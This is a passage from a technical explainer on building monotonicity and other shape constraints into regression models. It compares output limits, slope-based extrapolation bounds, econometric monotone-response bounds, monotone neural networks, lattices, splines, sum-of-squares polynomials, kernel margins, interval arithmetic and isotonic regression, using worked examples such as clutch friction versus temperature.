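Known limits on the output provide a guarantee that monotonicity does not. If the true value lies between l and u, moving any prediction outside that range to the nearer limit always reduces its error. A prediction above u is also above the true value, so lowering it to u reduces the error by exactly the distance moved. The same is true of raising a prediction below l to l. This holds for any model and any input, however far from the data.

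For example, suppose that a plate at 220 °C has a friction coefficient of 0.10, and that the coefficient must lie between 0 and 0.3. Two of the functions g considered earlier predicted 0.59 and −0.39 at that temperature. Clipping these predictions to 0.3 and 0 reduces their errors from 0.49 each to 0.20 and 0.10. Clipping wouldn't change a prediction of 0.29, which has an error of 0.19, because it is already within the allowed range.

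Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, prove a version for whole functions. They start from an anchor, such as a coarse simulator or an older model, whose root-mean-square error over the extrapolation region is known to be at most δ. The true function then lies in a ball of radius δ around the anchor. If a fitted model lies a distance Δ outside the ball, replacing it with the nearest function in the ball reduces its error by at least

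Δ · √(Δ / (δ + Δ))

and by at most Δ. With δ = 1, a model 3 units outside improves by between 2.6 and 3 units, and a model 0.1 units outside by between 0.03 and 0.1. The guarantee requires a true value of δ, since too small a radius may exclude the true function. It also requires that "nearest" refer to distance over the extrapolation region.

A monotonicity constraint imposed during fitting doesn't meet the second requirement, because the fit minimizes error over the training domain. Suppose the true function is x², which rises throughout the interval from 0 to 2, and a sensor that reads low by 0.1x takes dense measurements between 0 and 1. The least-squares quadratic is x² − 0.1x, which falls slightly until x = 0.05. The best quadratic that never falls on the interval is about 0.906x² − 0.019. The constraint reduces the root-mean-square error against the true function between 0 and 1 from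 0.0577 to 0.0573. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the unconstrained fit predicts 3.80 and the constrained one 3.61, so the constraint almost doubles the error there even though it is true.

Removing the dip by lowering the coefficient of x² barely changes the fit between 0 and 1, but it changes the prediction at 2 by a lot. The data can't show whether that change improves the prediction, because the same readings could also have come from the function 0.9x² and a sensor with a different error. In that case, the constraint would have moved the prediction from 3.80 almost exactly to the true value of 3.60.

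An engineer could instead correct the predictions after fitting, by replacing them with the nearest non-decreasing function over the region beyond the data. Non-decreasing functions form a convex set, so the geometry behind the guarantee still applies, and the root-mean-square error over that region can't increase. But the unconstrained quadratic already rises beyond x = 1, so this correction wouldn't change it. When the correction does change the predictions, it can make individual ones worse. If the true values at two successive inputs are 3 and 3 and the model predicts 3 and 1, the nearest non-decreasing predictions are 2 and 2, which makes the first prediction wrong.

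### A direction but not a rate

Three formulas with two coefficients each satisfy f(0.8) = 0.9 and f(1) = 1. At x = 2, the straight line 0.5 + 0.5x gives 1.5, the power law x^0.47 gives 1.39, and the curve a(1 − exp(−bx)), which levels off, gives 1.22. At x = 21, they give 11, about 4.2 and about 1.3. All three rise everywhere, so a monotonicity constraint can't help choose among them.

A constant function never falls, so it also satisfies the constraint. Constraining a model to be monotone therefore leaves most of its default behaviour outside the data unchanged. A monotone tree ensemble still predicts a constant there, and a monotone network of tanh units still flattens. A monotone ReLU network still continues in a straight line, but the line can't slope the wrong way. If f rises to 1.5 at x = 2, a tree ensemble that fits the data perfectly predicts about 1 there, with or without the constraint.

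A minimum rate has a much larger effect. If the engineer knows that f rises by at least 0.2 per unit, no tree ensemble can satisfy the constraint beyond its last threshold, and no tanh network can satisfy it indefinitely, so the engineer would have to change the model class. But engineers know the direction of an effect far more often than its minimum rate, as with friction and temperature.

### Taking the slope limits from the data

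Pfister and Bühlmann offer a way to obtain limits on the rate when physics doesn't provide them. They assume that the function's derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside, in any direction. With one input and first derivatives, let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes of f within the training domain. For any x to the right of the data,

max [f(x₀) + m(x − x₀)] ≤ f(x) ≤ min [f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)]

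where the maximum and minimum run over all points x₀ in the training domain. Each x₀ gives a valid pair of limits, and the formula keeps the tightest. Beyond the edge of the data the tightest come from the edge itself, which gives 1 + m and 1 + M in the example. In a gap between two clusters of data, points on both sides contribute. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function satisfying the assumption lies within the limits, and that some such functions come as close to them as one likes. The midpoint of the range is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error.

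The first-order assumption is stronger than it may sound. Let f(x) = 0.1 + 1.4x − 0.5x² between 0 and 1, which agrees with the two values used so far. Its slope decreases from 1.4 to 0.4 across the interval. Under the first-order assumption, the slope stays between 0.4 and 1.4 beyond the data, so f(2) lies between 1.4 and 2.4. If f instead never falls and is concave, its slope stays between 0 and 0.4, so f(2) lies between 1 and 1.4, and the two ranges share only the value 1.4. Under the second-order assumption, the curvature stays constant and f(2) is exactly 0.9, which violates monotonicity. Each assumption is a plausible reading of the same exact data. Many physical responses are still rising but flattening at the edge of their data, and they break the first-order assumption as soon as they flatten any further.

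In practice, the slopes have to come from a fitted model. The Xtrapolation procedure starts with any model's predictions at the measured inputs. It estimates derivatives there by fitting small polynomials to nearby predictions, using a random forest to determine which points count as nearby. It then puts these estimates into the formulas, using only the measured inputs as candidates for x₀. When estimation error makes the lower limit exceed the upper one, the procedure sets both to their average. With several inputs, it uses only first derivatives, because higher orders would take too much computation. The estimated limits converge to the true ones if the fitted model and its derivatives converge to the true function and its derivatives.

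Pfister and Bühlmann tested it on simulated functions made of straight pieces, with two or eight inputs, after removing a quarter of each input's range from the training data. They chose the slopes so that the assumption held. The estimated limits became more accurate with more data when the starting model was a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network, but not when it was a linear regression, which couldn't fit the functions. In 22 of the 50 simulations with two inputs and 1,600 samples, the upper and lower limits coincided outside the data, so the assumption determined the function there. That can happen when the missing stretch lies between measured ones and has the steepest or shallowest slope. In the other 28, a range of values remained. The starting models disagreed outside the data, but their predictions became nearly the same once Xtrapolation replaced them with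 the midpoints between the limits.

Pfister and Bühlmann also used real data to predict the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and the age of an abalone from measurements of the animal and its shell. They sorted each data set by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight parts and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard 80 percent prediction intervals contained too few of the true values in some of the held-out parts. The intervals widened by Xtrapolation did not have this problem, but they were sometimes wider than necessary. Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that the assumption holds in both data sets, though they acknowledge that no one can check it outside the data. The evidence is weaker for prediction beyond the last measurement, because six of the eight parts have data on both sides.

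### Monotone responses in econometrics

Economists face a similar gap when they ask what someone would have earned with more schooling, because they observe each person's wage at only one level of schooling. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, asks what follows if each person's response function, here wage as a function of schooling, is monotone, or both concave and monotone, without assuming anything about why people chose their level of schooling. He finds all the functions that have the assumed shape and pass through a person's one observed point. These functions limit what the person's wage could be at other levels of schooling, and he averages those limits over the population.

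Let z be the level a person received, y the outcome, and y₀ and y₁ the lowest and highest possible outcomes. If the response never falls, anyone who received less than t would have at least their present outcome at t, and at most y₁. Anyone who received more than t would have at most their present outcome, and at least y₀. The average outcome at level t is therefore at least

Σ E[y | z = s] · P(z = s), summed over s ≤ t, plus y₀ · P(z > t)

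and at most

Σ E[y | z = s] · P(z = s), summed over s ≥ t, plus y₁ · P(z < t)

If t is higher than any level in the data, the lower limit is today's average outcome and the upper limit is y₁. This matches the earlier result that f(2) was at least 1 and had no upper limit unless the output had one.

Manski (1994), in *Simultaneity with Downward Sloping Demand*, had already applied this reasoning to falling functions and illustrated it with crime and policing in 22 Wisconsin cities. The cities had between 13.4 and 32.8 police officers per 10,000 residents and averaged about 537 serious crimes per 10,000. If more police never means more crime in any of these cities, then with 40 officers per 10,000 in each, the average crime rate would be between 0 and 537. With 10, it would be at least 537, and the assumption sets no upper limit. Milwaukee and Racine had the most police and also had high crime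 rates, but that doesn't contradict the assumption, which is about how crime would change within a city if its police numbers changed, not about differences between cities.

The assumption doesn't link one city's response to another's, so data from other cities can't narrow the range for a given city. A regression usually gives a much narrower range because it assumes that all the cities share the same slope.

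Concavity narrows Manski's range just as it did for f. If a person's response is concave and is not negative at zero treatment, a line from the origin through the observed point gives an upper limit at every higher level. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, used data on 1,280 American men to estimate how much a year of college adds to the logarithm of hourly wages. They also assumed that people who chose more schooling would on average earn at least as much as the others at any given level of schooling. Monotonicity alone gives no upper limit. Adding concavity gives a limit of 0.608, adding the assumption about choice instead gives 0.138, and adding both gives 0.115. The lower limit is zero in all four cases, because these assumptions allow for the possibility that college adds nothing. Assuming instead that log wages rise in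 a straight line with schooling and that schooling is unrelated to ability gives a single estimate, 0.131.

The figure of 0.608 is high partly because the lines start from the origin of a scale that numbers five schooling groups from 1 to 5. Counting years of schooling instead would give a lower figure. Keeping the lowest of several noisy limits also biases the estimates. Three corrections for this bias raise the figure of 0.115 to 0.119, 0.122 and 0.129, the last of which is barely below the straight-line estimate.

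### Which knowledge narrows the answer most

The table compares several assumptions about f, given the exact measurements f(1) = 1 and f(0.8) = 0.9. Each row is a separate assumption.

| What the engineer knows | f(2) | f(21) |
|---|---|---|
| f never falls | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| f never falls and never exceeds 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| f never falls and is concave | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 11 |
| The slope beyond x = 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 5 to 9 |
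| f never falls and levels off towards 1.3 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.3 |
| f is a straight line | 1.5 | 11 |

How the constraints rank depends on how far the engineer extrapolates. At x = 2, slope limits give a narrower range than an output limit of 3, but at x = 21 they give a wider one, because the range they allow grows with every unit of x. An output limit keeps the range to a fixed width at any distance, as does a known final value combined with monotonicity. The final value alone would not be enough, because f could take any value before settling.

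Statisticians who study rare events use a different kind of limiting behaviour. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes a method by Buriticá and Engelke that converts the input and the output to a common scale according to how unusual each value is. On that scale, the median output for an extreme input x\* is in many cases close to

ax\* + b(x\*)^β

with a between −1 and 1, and β at least 0 and less than 1. Data from the upper end of the measured range supply the coefficients, and the formula extends the curve. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, prove that this controls the relative error beyond the data, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size. The method needs inputs that vary at random and occasionally take extreme values, as rainfall does. It is probably less suitable for a test rig whose operators chose to stop at 6 megapascals.

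A full formula reduces the range of possible values at an unmeasured input to a single value, apart from the effect of noise on its coefficients. Part of a formula can also help a lot. Xu and colleagues studied networks that operate on graphs, such as road maps, and built the nonlinear steps of a known algorithm into them. For example, an algorithm for finding shortest paths repeatedly adds the length of a road to a distance already found and keeps the smallest total. If the network takes the minimum by design, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. With suitable training data, such networks predicted well on graphs with sizes and road lengths outside the training range. A constraint that the shortest path never gets shorter when a road gets longer would also be correct, but it does not determine how much longer the path becomes.

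## How a constraint is built into a model

If friction must never rise with temperature between 50 and 220 °C, its slope must be zero or negative at every temperature in that range, but a computer can evaluate the slope at only finitely many of them. A hard constraint is a condition the fitted model cannot violate. An engineer can impose one by choosing a model class in which every function has the required shape, or by using software that proves each candidate has that shape. A soft constraint only adds a penalty for violations, so a model may still violate it if it fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty.

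An optimistic check tests a candidate at sampled points and can miss violations between them. For example, the friction formula with the term 0.1/(T − 180) jumps from far below zero to far above it at 180 °C. A check of the slope misses this jump at any sample points, because the term's slope, −0.1/(T − 180)², is negative wherever it exists. Checking the friction values at 55, 65 and so on up to 215 °C would also miss the jump, because the term is at most 0.02 in magnitude at those temperatures.

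A pessimistic check computes guaranteed bounds over the whole region and accepts a model only if the bounds satisfy the constraint. Between 50 and 220 °C, T − 180 runs from −130 to 40. This range includes zero, so the term has no finite bounds and the check rejects the formula. But guaranteed bounds are often wider than the true range, so a pessimistic check can reject valid models. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) explains that a pessimistic check can be trusted when it accepts a model, and an optimistic check when it rejects one.

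### Networks with weights of fixed sign

Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, makes a neural network monotone by fixing the signs of its weights. The network first computes many linear functions of the inputs. If an input should raise the output, each of its weights has the form exp(z), and if it should lower the output, −exp(z). Training can then set z to any value without changing the sign. The network divides the linear functions into groups, finds the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these:

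f(x) = min over groups k of [ max over j in group k of (wₖⱼ · x − tₖⱼ) ]

When a constrained input rises, all the linear functions move in the required direction, so their maxima and the minimum of those maxima do too. This holds however far the input is from the data. Taking the maxima lets the network fit convex parts of the target, and taking the minimum lets it fit concave parts.

Sill proves that such a network can approximate, to any accuracy, any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a box. His proof uses one group for each point of a grid. With D inputs, slopes of at most α and a grid spacing of δ, the error is at most Dαδ. For five inputs and slopes of at most 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 this way would require a spacing of 0.02 and about 300 million groups. In practice, Sill used two to five groups for a problem with ten inputs.

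Training is harder than the formula suggests, because each example corrects only the one linear function that determines the output at that point. According to *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020), functions that acquire high values early come to dominate their groups, and the others stop changing. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Monotonic Networks*, likewise reports that the network often gets stuck in poor solutions. Both replace the maximum and minimum with smooth versions. A common smooth maximum of values a₁, a₂ and so on is

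(1/β) · log(Σ exp(βaᵢ))

which approaches the true maximum as β grows. For the values 1 and 0.8 with β = 5, it gives 1.06, and the smaller value receives 27 percent of any correction instead of none. The smooth maximum still rises with each of its inputs, so the network stays monotone.

An ordinary network can be made monotonic by making all its weights non-negative, but with ReLU units it can then represent only convex functions, because adding or composing rising convex functions gives another convex function. It could represent friction that falls more and more slowly as temperature rises (after reversing the sign of the input), but not a plate temperature that levels off as braking energy rises. Units such as tanh avoid this restriction, but the network then levels off far from the data.

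Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve the problem by alternating layers of ReLU units with layers of their mirror image, min(0, z). Two such layers can produce

max(0, min(1, αx + 0.5))

which rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/α and is nearly a step when α is large. They prove that three hidden layers of alternating units can match any monotone function at any finite set of points. In the version they recommend for practice, the weights can have either sign and the activation adapts to it: a negative weight on a falling activation gives a rising contribution. This removes the need for transformations such as exp(z), which make training sensitive to the starting weights.

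The Max-Monotone Network, a newer design in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), also uses Sill's groups, but it passes each group's maximum through a small single-input monotone network before taking the minimum. If these small networks left their inputs unchanged, the design would be Sill's network plus one extra branch that starts from the largest input. The paper proves that the design is monotone and can approximate any monotone function.

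*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that monotone networks, whose weights have fixed signs, can need many more units than unrestricted networks to approximate the same monotone function. It does not establish how well gradient descent trains monotone networks or how well they predict on new data.

### Grids, splines and trees

Other model classes achieve monotonicity by ordering their stored values. A lattice model stores one value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. For example, a friction model with grid points at pressures of 2, 4 and 6 megapascals and temperatures of 50, 100 and 150 °C has nine values to fit. If, at each pressure, no value exceeds the one at the next lower temperature, the interpolated friction never rises with temperature anywhere on the grid. These requirements are linear inequalities, and Haider and colleagues describe how Gupta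 and colleagues fit the values under them as a convex optimization problem, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

The guarantee holds only within the grid. To predict at 220 °C, the engineer would have to add grid points there, and no test would determine their values. The ordering would only keep them at or below the values at 150 °C. The number of values also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten grid points per input, two inputs require 100 values and six require a million.

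A spline joins polynomial pieces smoothly and is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps. If the weights on successive bumps never fall, neither does the spline. Pya Arnqvist (2024), in *On some extensions of shape-constrained generalized additive modelling in R*, describes software that writes the weights as

γ₁ = β₁, γ₂ = β₁ + exp(β₂), γ₃ = β₁ + exp(β₂) + exp(β₃)

and so on, so the weights rise whatever the values of β. The exponentials make the fit nonlinear, so it needs algorithms of its own. Each constrained spline takes one or two inputs, and the model adds several splines together to handle more. In one example, an unconstrained spline for the size of spruce trees dipped between days 400 and 500, which is implausible for growing trees, and Pya Arnqvist imposed a rising spline instead.

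Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If friction must not rise with temperature, the software can reject any split that gives the hotter side a higher value than the cooler side. It also has to control later splits. Haider and colleagues explain that XGBoost, a widely used program, does this by passing upper and lower limits down from each split to the later ones.

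For example, if a split gives 0.13 to cool plates and 0.11 to hot ones, a limit of 0.12 can separate the two sides. Every later value must be at least 0.12 on the cool side and at most 0.12 on the hot side. This is stricter than necessary, because monotonicity only compares plates at the same pressure. At high pressure, 0.11 for cool plates and 0.10 for hot ones would be valid, but the limit rules them out in that tree. The sum of monotone trees is monotone everywhere, including beyond the data, where it is constant. Kronberger and colleagues tried XGBoost on their smooth test problems with few inputs but left it out because its errors were much larger than those of symbolic regression.

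### Polynomials with a sum of squares as their derivative

A square is never negative, so neither is a sum of squares. Suppose f(x) = x³ − x² + x. Its derivative is

3x² − 2x + 1 = 3(x − 1/3)² + 2/3

Both terms on the right are squares of polynomials (the second is the square of a constant), which proves that f rises everywhere. We can look for such proofs while fitting the model. For a general cubic a + bx + cx² + dx³, the derivative is b + 2cx + 3dx², and it is a sum of squares exactly when the matrix

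[ b  c ; c  3d ]

has no negative eigenvalues, which means that b ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and 3bd ≥ c². Minimizing the squared error under a condition of this kind is a semidefinite program. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best fit without getting stuck in a local optimum. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) describes the same approach for several inputs, with one such condition for each monotone input.

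Often the constraint should hold only in a limited region. For example, x² increases between 0 and 1, but its derivative, 2x, is negative below zero and so is not a sum of squares. It can still be written as 2x² + x(1 − x) · 2, where both terms are non-negative between 0 and 1. To impose monotonicity on that interval, the solver looks for a derivative of the form s₀(x) + x(1 − x)s₁(x), where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares. This form does not guarantee monotonicity outside the interval, where x(1 − x) is negative. For the clutch, the engineer would have to choose a region that extends to 220 °C.

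With one input, this method excludes no valid fits, because every non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares. With more inputs, it can exclude some, because Hilbert showed in 1888 that not all non-negative polynomials in several variables are sums of squares. An exact test would be too slow in general. Hall (2018), in *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials with and without Semidefinite Programming*, notes that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. She also proves that deciding whether a cubic is convex over a box is NP-hard. The restriction need not prevent a good fit if there is enough data. *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2020) proves that its estimates converge to the true function as the amount of data grows.

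The main practical limit is size. A polynomial of degree d in n inputs has

(n + d)! / (n! d!)

terms. For degree eight, that is 45 terms with two inputs and 1,287 with five. Kronberger and colleagues needed degrees of up to eight to fit their test problems, which had five inputs on average, and many of the polynomials were fits to only 100 data points. For a problem with nine inputs, they stopped at degree five because of the run time, and a polynomial of that size already has 2,002 terms.

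### Kernel regression with a safety margin

Like the Gaussian process described earlier, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of kernel functions. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on ‖f‖, a number that grows with the size and roughness of the fitted function. *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* (Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, 2020) uses ‖f‖ to turn a check of the constraint at finitely many points into a guarantee that it also holds between them.

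Suppose f should never fall on an interval. They cover the interval with points xₘ so that every x lies within a distance δ of one of them. For any function in the class, the slope can't change much over that distance:

|f′(x) − f′(xₘ)| ≤ η‖f‖

where η depends only on the kernel and δ. They therefore require f′(xₘ) ≥ η‖f‖ at each of the points instead of f′(xₘ) ≥ 0. The slope can then drop by at most η‖f‖ between points and can't become negative anywhere in the interval.

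For the Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 0.5, η is about 7δ when δ is small. One hundred evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 2 with δ = 0.01, so η is about 0.07, and doubling the number of points halves it. The margin excludes some functions that satisfy the constraint, but we can bound how much this worsens the fit by solving the problem twice, once with the margin and once with η set to zero. The objective value of the best constrained fit lies between the two results. If the two values are close, the function fitted with the margin must be close to that best fit.

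In the worst case, each step of the solver takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of measurements and covering points. At 20 points per input, two inputs need 400 covering points and six need 64 million. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó tested their method on nine data sets with one to three inputs, using fewer than 100 covering points for each. They fitted curves for several quantiles, such as the level below which 30 percent of the outputs lie, and required that the curves not cross. Compared with a method that only penalizes crossing, their average error was lower on four data sets and higher on five, so guaranteeing that the curves don't cross reduced accuracy little.

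They also measured how often an unconstrained fit breaks a true constraint. They drew 30 points from the curve y = x² between x = −2 and x = 2 and added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 4. The true curve rises between x = 0 and x = 2, so they required the constrained fits to rise there too. They repeated this 1,000 times at each noise level. The constrained fits were monotonic on that interval by construction, while the unconstrained fits violated monotonicity there even when the noise was very low, and the violations increased rapidly with the noise.

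In an example with a noise standard deviation of 1, the constrained and unconstrained fits nearly agreed outside the interval from 0 to 2. Both fits had measurements to follow between −2 and 0, so this agreement doesn't test extrapolation. But there is reason to expect the same beyond the data, because under a kernel with a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between function values two units apart is only about 0.0003. Correcting a dip in one place therefore has almost no effect that far away. A constraint on a polynomial can have distant effects, but they may be harmful, as in the earlier quadratic fit.

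A constraint should therefore cover the region where the engineer wants predictions. In another of their examples, Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó fitted quantile curves for household spending on food against income. They constrained the curves not to cross within the range of measured incomes, but some crossed just outside it. Requiring the curves to be concave within that range as well reduced the crossing.

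Extending the region takes more covering points but no more measurements. The region can't be extended indefinitely, however, because a fit with a Gaussian kernel returns to zero far from the data and so can't satisfy a positive lower bound there.

### Penalties at sampled points

A penalty is the easiest constraint to add to an existing model. For friction that should not rise with temperature, the engineer chooses a set of sample points s and minimizes

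mean of (μᵢ − f(pᵢ, Tᵢ))² + λ · mean over s of max(0, ∂f/∂T)²

The second term is zero wherever the slope has the right sign. The method works with any model whose slope we can compute, and it can include convexity or output limits in the same way.

No finite λ removes a violation completely if the data favour it. Suppose the model is a straight line in temperature and noise gives the least-squares fit a positive slope c₀. Let A be the variance of the temperatures in the tests. Any other slope c adds A(c − c₀)² to the mean squared error, and the penalty adds λc² if c is positive. The sum is smallest at

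c = c₀ · A / (A + λ)

which is still positive. If λ equals A, half of the violation remains, and if λ is 99 times A, 1 percent remains. A large λ has its own cost in a flexible model, because training may concentrate on the penalty before it has found a good fit.

Sartor and colleagues object that penalties usually apply only at the training inputs, so the model may break the constraint elsewhere. But a penalty on the slope needs no measured output, so it can be applied at other inputs too. In *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression*, Kubalík and Babuška (2025) generate artificial sample points for each constraint and add the violations at those points to the training error. Their networks are made of operations such as multiplication, division and sine, so the finished network is a formula. The clutch engineer could likewise place sample points at 220 °C.

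Checking a constraint at a finite set of points can still miss violations elsewhere, and the points cover the input space more sparsely as the number of inputs grows. With six inputs, 10,000 points are equivalent to a grid with fewer than five values per input. Some methods therefore verify the model after training. Haider and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues that uses an exact optimization method to check whether a ReLU network is monotone. If it isn't, the program increases the penalty and trains the network again. Another method, by Bladek and Krawiec, searches for a point where a candidate formula violates the constraint and adds that point to the training set. These checks can guarantee that the constraint holds, but Sartor and colleagues warn that they can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

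### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed bounds on a formula's output by replacing each input with its whole range. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then u + v lies in [a + c, b + d], and similar rules cover multiplication, exponentials and other functions. One pass through the formula gives bounds that hold for every combination of inputs in those ranges. To check monotonicity, the software works out the formula for the derivative and then bounds that.

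The function f(x) = x³ − x² + x from the section on polynomials shows how a valid model can fail this check. On [0, 1], its derivative 3x² − 2x + 1 is never below 2/3, so f satisfies the constraint. The first row of the table gives the interval arithmetic result for the whole domain, and the other rows give the results for three smaller pieces.

| Range of x | 3x² | −2x | 3x² − 2x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
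| [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [−2, 0] | [−1, 4] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1.75] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.75, 1.6875] | [−1.5, −1] | [0.25, 1.6875] |
| [0.75, 1] | [1.6875, 3] | [−2, −1.5] | [0.6875, 2.5] |

On the whole domain, the lower bound is −1, so the check rejects f. Reaching −1 would require both x = 0, to make 3x² equal 0, and x = 1, to make −2x equal −2. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, which is known as the dependency problem. For the same reason, it bounds x − x on [0, 1] by [−1, 1] instead of zero.

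On smaller pieces, the values of the two occurrences can differ by less. All three pieces have lower bounds of at least zero, so the check accepts f. Splitting the domain only at 0.5 would not have been enough, because the bounds on [0.5, 1] are [−0.25, 3].

Rewriting the derivative as 3(x − 1/3)² + 2/3 also solves the problem, because x now occurs only once. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, [2/3, 2], without any splitting. The same function can therefore pass or fail the check depending on how its formula is written. Splitting works however the formula is written, but it takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Splitting each of six inputs into three pieces, for example, gives 729 boxes.

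### Searching for formulas that pass

Symbolic regression needs a fast way to check constraints because it tries so many formulas. Kronberger and colleagues use interval arithmetic for this check in a genetic programming search, which improves a population of 1,000 formulas over many generations. To choose each parent for a new formula, the program draws five formulas at random and takes the one with the lowest error. It then combines parts of two parents and sometimes changes a part at random.

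Before calculating a formula's error, the program bounds its output and the relevant derivatives. If the bounds break any constraint, the formula receives an NMSE of 100, the same as always predicting the average. Such formulas rarely become parents. The score is the same whether a formula violates a constraint slightly, violates it badly, or, like the cubic, satisfies it but has bounds that are too wide. Kronberger and colleagues suggest that this may slow the search and reduce the variety of formulas in it, which could explain why the formulas from their constrained searches often predicted less accurately.

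Another algorithm keeps two populations of formulas, one for those that pass the constraint check and one for those that fail. It selects passing formulas for low error and failing formulas for how little they violate the constraints. A small change to a failing formula can produce one that passes and moves to the other population, so useful parts of failing formulas are not lost. The algorithm searches only sums of a few terms and sets the terms' weights by ordinary least squares.

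Haider and colleagues instead minimize each violation along with the error. A violation is measured by how far the computed bounds go past the allowed limit. For the cubic, the lower bound on the slope is −1 and the limit is 0, so the violation is 1. A formula with a lower bound of −0.1 would have a violation of only 0.1, so the search can rank it as closer to passing. With n constraints there are n + 1 quantities to minimize, or eleven for a problem with nine monotone inputs and a non-negative output. One of their algorithms, NSGA-II, favours formulas for which no other formula is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. If the constraints are too difficult to satisfy together, the search still returns formulas that satisfy some of them.

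This makes the constraints soft during the search, but the check is still pessimistic, so any formula with a computed violation of zero is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints throughout the box.

The guarantee applies only to the exact formula that the program checked. In Haider and colleagues' tests, one of the constrained searches adjusted the coefficients after the check. At the highest noise level, 12.2 percent of its final formulas broke a constraint. The version that rejected failing formulas without this later adjustment produced no formulas that broke a constraint.

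Haider and colleagues consider the effect on run time small, since bounding a formula takes only slightly longer than evaluating it at one data point. But working out the derivatives also takes time. In tests by Kronberger and colleagues, constraints made the genetic programming searches about five times slower and the two-population algorithm about twice as slow as its unconstrained counterpart. The relative slowdown was smaller on larger data sets, because finding the derivatives takes the same time regardless of the number of measurements.

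### Coverage and cost

The table compares the methods for a monotonicity constraint.

| Method | Guarantee | Region covered | Number of inputs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with fixed signs | Hard | Everywhere | Many | Ordinary training, but may need a larger network |
| Boosted trees with limits | Hard | Everywhere, but constant beyond the data | Many | A simple check at each split |
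| Lattice | Hard | The grid | Few, as grid values multiply | Convex problem with many inequalities |
| Ordered splines | Hard | Range of the spline | One or two per spline, several splines per model | Nonlinear fit |
| Sum-of-squares polynomial | Hard, but may exclude valid fits | Chosen region | Few at high degree | Semidefinite program that grows quickly |
| Kernel regression with a margin | Hard, but may exclude valid fits | Chosen bounded region | One to three in tests | Up to the cube of the number of points |
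| Penalty at sampled points | None between or at the points | Wherever the samples are | Many, with thin coverage | Slopes at every sample in each training step |
| Interval check, rejecting formulas | Hard, but may reject valid formulas | Chosen box | Up to nine in tests | About five times the run time in one study |
| Interval check, violations as objectives | Only for formulas with zero violation | Chosen box | Up to nine in tests | Derivatives and bounds for every formula |

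For a clutch with two inputs, all of these are practical to compute, and the engineer can choose the model class that extrapolates most plausibly to 220 °C. With twenty inputs, even a grid of three values per input has about 3.5 billion points, too many for a single lattice or for a kernel method that has to cover the region. Networks and trees can still guarantee monotonicity.

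## Why a true constraint reduces the effect of noise among the data

Suppose an engineer takes four measurements at increasing inputs and gets 1, 3, 2 and 4, but knows that the true quantity never falls as the input increases. The drop from 3 to 2 must be due to noise. Isotonic regression, the least-squares fit that never falls, replaces those two values with their average and gives 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If the true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sum of squared errors falls from 2 to 0.5.

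With more measurements, the method keeps merging, or "pooling", neighbouring groups whose averages are out of order until all the averages are in order. The result is a staircase in which the height of each step is the average of the measurements it covers. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2017) explains that the data determine the number and length of the steps, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a smoothing setting.

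### Projection onto a convex set

Pooling reduces the error here for a geometric reason that applies to many other constraints. The n measurements form a point Y in n-dimensional space, and the true values at the same inputs form another point θ. The sequences that never fall form a set C. Isotonic regression projects Y onto C, which means it finds the point θ̂ in C nearest to Y.

The set C is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If Y lies outside C, the line from θ̂ to Y therefore makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from θ̂ to any other point of C. If θ is in C, it follows that

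‖Y − θ‖² ≥ ‖Y − θ̂‖² + ‖θ̂ − θ‖²

So projection reduces the summed squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the values. In the example, that squared distance is 0.5 and the error falls by 1.5.

An engineer would usually compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one from the same class, not with the raw measurements. Meyer (2008), in *Inference Using Shape-Restricted Regression Splines*, states that if the true function has the required shape, the constrained spline fit is at least as close to it at the measured inputs as the unconstrained fit. The same argument works for polynomials and any other model that is linear in its coefficients, because the constrained fit is then the projection of the unconstrained one.

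### Where the guarantee fails

The argument holds only if the true values are in the set onto which we project. A false constraint excludes them, and a model class that is too small can also exclude them. Suppose the true values at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and we fit a quadratic to exact measurements of them. The best quadratic falls on the left. Requiring the quadratic never to fall between −2 and 2 raises the summed squared error from 0.11 to 0.23, although the true values never fall.

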